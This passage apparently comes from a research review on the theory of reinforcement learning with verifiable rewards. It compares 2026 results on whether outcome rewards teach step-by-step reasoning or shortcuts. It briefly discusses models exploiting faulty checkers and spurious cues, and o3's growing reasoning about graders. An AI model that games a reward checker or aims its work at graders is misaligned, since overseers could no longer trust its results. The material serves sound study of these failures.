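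Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in one step. With intermediate steps, the model can follow the links forward. It could also wander until it happens to reach the right end, moving mostly backward, sometimes forward, and almost never to the other chain. Both strategies can earn nearly the full reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

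The important factor is how many training problems are easy. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the s-simplicity mass as the share of problems that start within s steps of the end of their chain. If each chain has 12 points and problems start equally often at each of the 11 points before the end, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11, or about 36%.

Suppose a share c of the training problems starts within a fixed number of steps of the end. By the main theorem, after a training time at most proportional to n²/(cε²), each step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. If ε is 1%, the model has about a 90% chance of following an 11-step chain without a mistake.

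The proof uses the symmetry of the task. The model treats all points alike, so three probabilities describe its behaviour: moving forward, moving backward and switching chains. Let h be the chance that an attempt includes at least one long jump, which changes the distance to the end by two or more. After such a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end, so

P(success) = (1 − h) × P(success without a long jump) + h × ½

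The rest of the proof shows that, with enough short problems, training makes forward steps more likely and the other two kinds less likely.

The same formula shows why the model needs easy problems to learn. Suppose it makes a long jump on 10% of its steps and otherwise moves forward. It solves 86.5% of three-step problems, and cutting the jumps to 9% raises this by about 1.2 percentage points. On 100-step problems it succeeds almost exactly half the time, and the same change adds less than 0.003 percentage points, so the reward barely favours jumping less. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

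The theorem covers a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, trained with exact gradients. The model must already slightly prefer forward steps to backward ones when training starts. The theorem also assumes a gap in difficulty, with no training problems of intermediate length, although the researchers suspect that this assumption is necessary only for their method of proof.

In an experiment without most of these simplifications, they trained a model on 12-point chains, using only problems of at most four steps. It then solved every test problem of up to eleven steps, always by following the links forward. Models trained on all lengths did slightly worse, with 99.3% accuracy. Longer problems only require the model to repeat a step it has already learned. Each problem shuffles the points anew, so any link can appear among the last four, and following a link takes the same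 operation anywhere in the chain.

Language models also needed easy problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1. When they trained it only on the hardest problems, it got 52.9% of such problems right, about the same as guessing. Training on a mix of all difficulties raised this to 96.2%, and a mix that stopped well short of the hardest problems still gave 91.6%. Training on difficulties 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%, so simply mixing several difficulties doesn't explain the improvement. Training only on very easy problems also failed, although it had worked in the chain experiment.

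### When a correct step pays off

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a more general condition. For any step the model might take, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | the model takes this step) / P(success | it takes a different one)

They prove that if the model learns from its successful attempts, the average push towards a step has the same sign as 1 − 1/ρ. Training therefore favours steps that make success more likely, much as GRPO favours features that are more common among successes. If correct steps keep a clear advantage throughout training, the time to learn a sequence grows with the square of its length. But in parity problems the advantage halves with each additional input bit, so learning time can grow exponentially with the number of bits.

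The ratio also depends on the base model. In one of their examples, a model sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and writes two digits. Writing "1, 1" always earns the reward, "2, 2" earns it only when the prompt is 1, and mixed pairs earn nothing. Let p be the model's initial chance of writing 1 at each position. Starting with 1 succeeds with probability p, while starting with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, so starting with 1 is more likely to succeed only if p is above ⅓. Below that, training drives the model to write "2, 2" every time. The model then earns the reward only 50% of the time, although always writing "1, 1" would earn it every time and is no harder to represent.

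Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also find in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that training only on long problems gives almost no learning signal. When training mixes lengths, progress on shorter problems makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is fairly steady if each length is at most a few times the previous one. With larger gaps, performance stays flat for long periods and then jumps suddenly, in a pattern that resembles grokking. Their proof assumes that wrong sequences of steps almost never reach the right final state, so a reward nearly always means that the model followed the intended steps.

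### The argument that rewards favour shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, a different group from the one that studied random rewards, reach the opposite conclusion. They divide the useful information in a problem into a reasoning feature C, which really determines the answer, and a shortcut S, which predicts it only in training. They then assume that S is much easier to learn than C and that, in training, C provides no information about the reward R once S is known:

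R ⊥ C | S

They conclude that training on outcomes favours an internal representation Z that depends only on S. Z then contains no information about C beyond what S provides, that is, I(Z; C | S) = 0.

The assumptions already contain nearly all of this conclusion. If C gives no information about the reward beyond what S gives, a model that uses only S can get as much reward as one that uses both. The proof then assumes, without deriving it, that training favors the easier feature. The final equation holds by definition for anything that depends only on S. The argument doesn't cover which attempts a model makes or how rewards change its weights. It would apply equally well to BERT's use of word overlap if "reward" were replaced with "label".

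Chen and colleagues also create a problem by defining R as whether the model's own answer is correct, which makes R depend on the model as well as the question. For a model that reasons perfectly, R is always 1, so the independence condition holds for any S, even a useless one. The condition makes more sense as the claim that, in training, the shortcut predicts the correct answer as well as the full reasoning does.

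Some training sets satisfy this version exactly, such as the maths problems whose index numbers matched their answers. A faulty checker can have the same effect. In a task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to write 12 digits, each 1 or 2, but the checker tests only the last two. All 1,024 strings that end correctly earn the same reward, though only one is the right answer.

The condition fails if any training problems contradict the shortcut. A cue that predicts a yes-or-no answer correctly 98% of the time leaves about 0.14 bits per problem unexplained. Over 100,000 problems, that is about 14,000 bits, which could justify learning a much more complex rule under Marty and colleagues' theory. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues also allow the condition to hold approximately, but they don't establish how small the exceptions must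 be for the model to still learn the shortcut.

They also argue that more data of the same kind can't fix the problem. If a shortcut agrees with the true reasoning on a share η of new problems and produces an error of at least δ on each of the others, the average error is at least (1 − η)δ, however large the training set. This is correct for a model that relies entirely on the shortcut, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

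Their experiments compare outcome rewards with process rewards, which score each step. They tested three models on 472 maths problems with the usual rules and with altered ones, such as adding before multiplying, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. With outcome rewards, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.2% under the usual rules and 43.6% under the altered ones. With process rewards, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

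This is good evidence that process rewards helped, but weak evidence that outcome rewards created the shortcut. The models learned the usual order of operations in pretraining, and Chen and colleagues report no scores from before either kind of reward training. They also found that simple classifiers could barely detect the altered operations in the outcome-trained models' internal activity, and they take this to mean that the reasoning feature has been screened off. But a model that gets 43.6% of the altered problems right must be using the new rules fairly often.

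### Penalising shortcuts that remain available

A model may come to rely less on a shortcut that it is still able to use. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's output as the sum of a structured part, which works similarly on familiar and new inputs, and a shortcut part, which fits only familiar ones. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on each part. This penalty, called regularisation, represents weight decay and the limits that reinforcement learning places on changes to the model.

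Let ε be the smallest error that the structured part can achieve on the training distribution by itself, and let ρ here be the penalty on that solution. They prove that

C₁ε ≤ error on new inputs ≤ C₂(ε + ρ)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The error on familiar inputs has a separate limit, which depends on how well the shortcut part can do. So a model can be almost perfect on familiar inputs while its performance on new ones still depends on whether the structured part has had enough steps to solve the problem.

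In the numerical example, the structured part must double a number but can multiply it by at most 1.1 at each step, so it needs at least eight steps. The shortcut part is in effect a table of memorised answers. The error on familiar inputs is below 0.006 for any number of steps. On new inputs, the error is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve polynomial equations under different token limits. Raising the training limit above 256 tokens didn't improve the model's score on polynomials, but its score on a separate test of mixed arithmetic kept rising up to a limit of 4,096. The difference remained even when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test. With training limits of 128 and 256, the reward stayed near zero until the responses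 suddenly became shorter, after which the model learned to answer with little written reasoning.

These experiments didn't vary the penalties, so they don't show that regularisation caused the improvement. Xue and colleagues also prove that repeating a computation can rule out some shortcuts altogether, which might explain the same results. In the string-inversion experiments, a shorter limit made derivation more common, so longer limits aren't always better.

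The theorem assumes that the penalty controls shortcuts without penalising the structured solution too heavily. This seems plausible for a table of memorised answers, where every entry adds to the penalty. It's much less plausible for a cue such as word overlap, which is simpler than the intended rule. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that natural-looking shortcuts might escape the penalty, and in that case more steps may not help.

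### Free energy with rewards

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of attempts, G is the average regret, and λ is again the local learning coefficient. The theory accounts for the fact that the agent produces its own data. Attempts may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the theory weights each one by how likely the policy being evaluated is to produce it, relative to the version that did.

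A simple policy with higher regret can therefore beat a complex one with lower regret, until the number of attempts reaches a critical value n*:

n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

To test whether real training goes through such stages, they put an agent in an 11-by-11 grid of open cells. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Later, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. Over 25 runs, the estimate averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

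If going straight to the cheese lowered regret by 0.05 compared with heading for the corner, these estimates would put n* at about 43,000 attempts. If the cheese were almost always in the corner, the difference in regret would be smaller and n* would be larger. This suggests why training might produce the corner-seeking agents that the minimax-regret theorems show only to be possible.

The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages, but it doesn't test the formula for n*. With some settings, the agent skipped the corner-seeking stage. In the last stage, λ gradually fell while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. As with the original formula, nobody has proved how the theory relates to gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues also assume that no attempt can do better than the best average return from its starting point, which is true if actions have predictable results.

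### Which conditions hold in practice

| Result | What it assumes about the wrong strategy | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | After a long jump, it succeeds half the time | Step-by-step reasoning, given enough easy problems |
| Huang and colleagues | It almost never earns the reward | Step-by-step reasoning, fastest with no large gaps in difficulty |
| Barzilai and colleagues | Its success depends on the base model's other steps | Whichever step makes success more likely |
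| Chen and colleagues | It earns as much as reasoning and is easier to learn | The shortcut |
| Xue and colleagues | It fits familiar inputs but incurs a penalty | Reasoning, once there are enough steps |
| Elliott and colleagues | It earns less but is simpler | The simpler strategy at first, then the better one |

The main disagreement is over how often a wrong strategy earns the reward. That depends on the problems and the checker, so none of these results can establish whether outcome rewards favour reasoning in general. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model's written thoughts must contain information about which steps are correct if the model predicts outcomes accurately, the outcome depends closely on the steps, and the outcome can't be predicted from the input alone. If a shortcut in the input makes the outcome predictable,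 this is no longer guaranteed.

Chen and colleagues' conditions fit the maths problems with index numbers and, because of the faulty checker, the lists of eastbound trains. They fit less well with the agent that searched the web whenever it saw a tag. *Spurious Tool Use* found that cues had a much stronger effect when their meaning matched the tool, but in the theory a cue's meaning can matter only by changing how easy the cue is to learn. Rewarding the agent for using tools only when a language model judged them necessary largely stopped the needless calls, which is consistent with the theory.

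The results on easy problems help explain why reinforcement learning worked in the rewriting experiment, where the base model could already solve half of the easiest problems. They don't explain how merged steps arose, because Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model already has every kind of step it needs and learns only when to use each one. Merged steps fit that assumption only if the model counts as having a step that it almost never takes before training.

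No result in the table explains why the string-inverting model guessed on unfamiliar problems. The chain theorem suggests that a step learned on short problems carries over to long ones, but the next step in the chain task is always of the same kind, so the theorem doesn't cover choosing between two methods on a new type of problem.

Improvement from random rewards is even harder to explain. These rewards give every step a task-advantage ratio of 1, so Barzilai and colleagues' formula predicts an average push of zero, yet some Qwen and OLMo models trained with them improved a lot. The growth of o3's reasoning about graders might fit the formula if such reasoning made success more likely, but nobody has measured whether it did.
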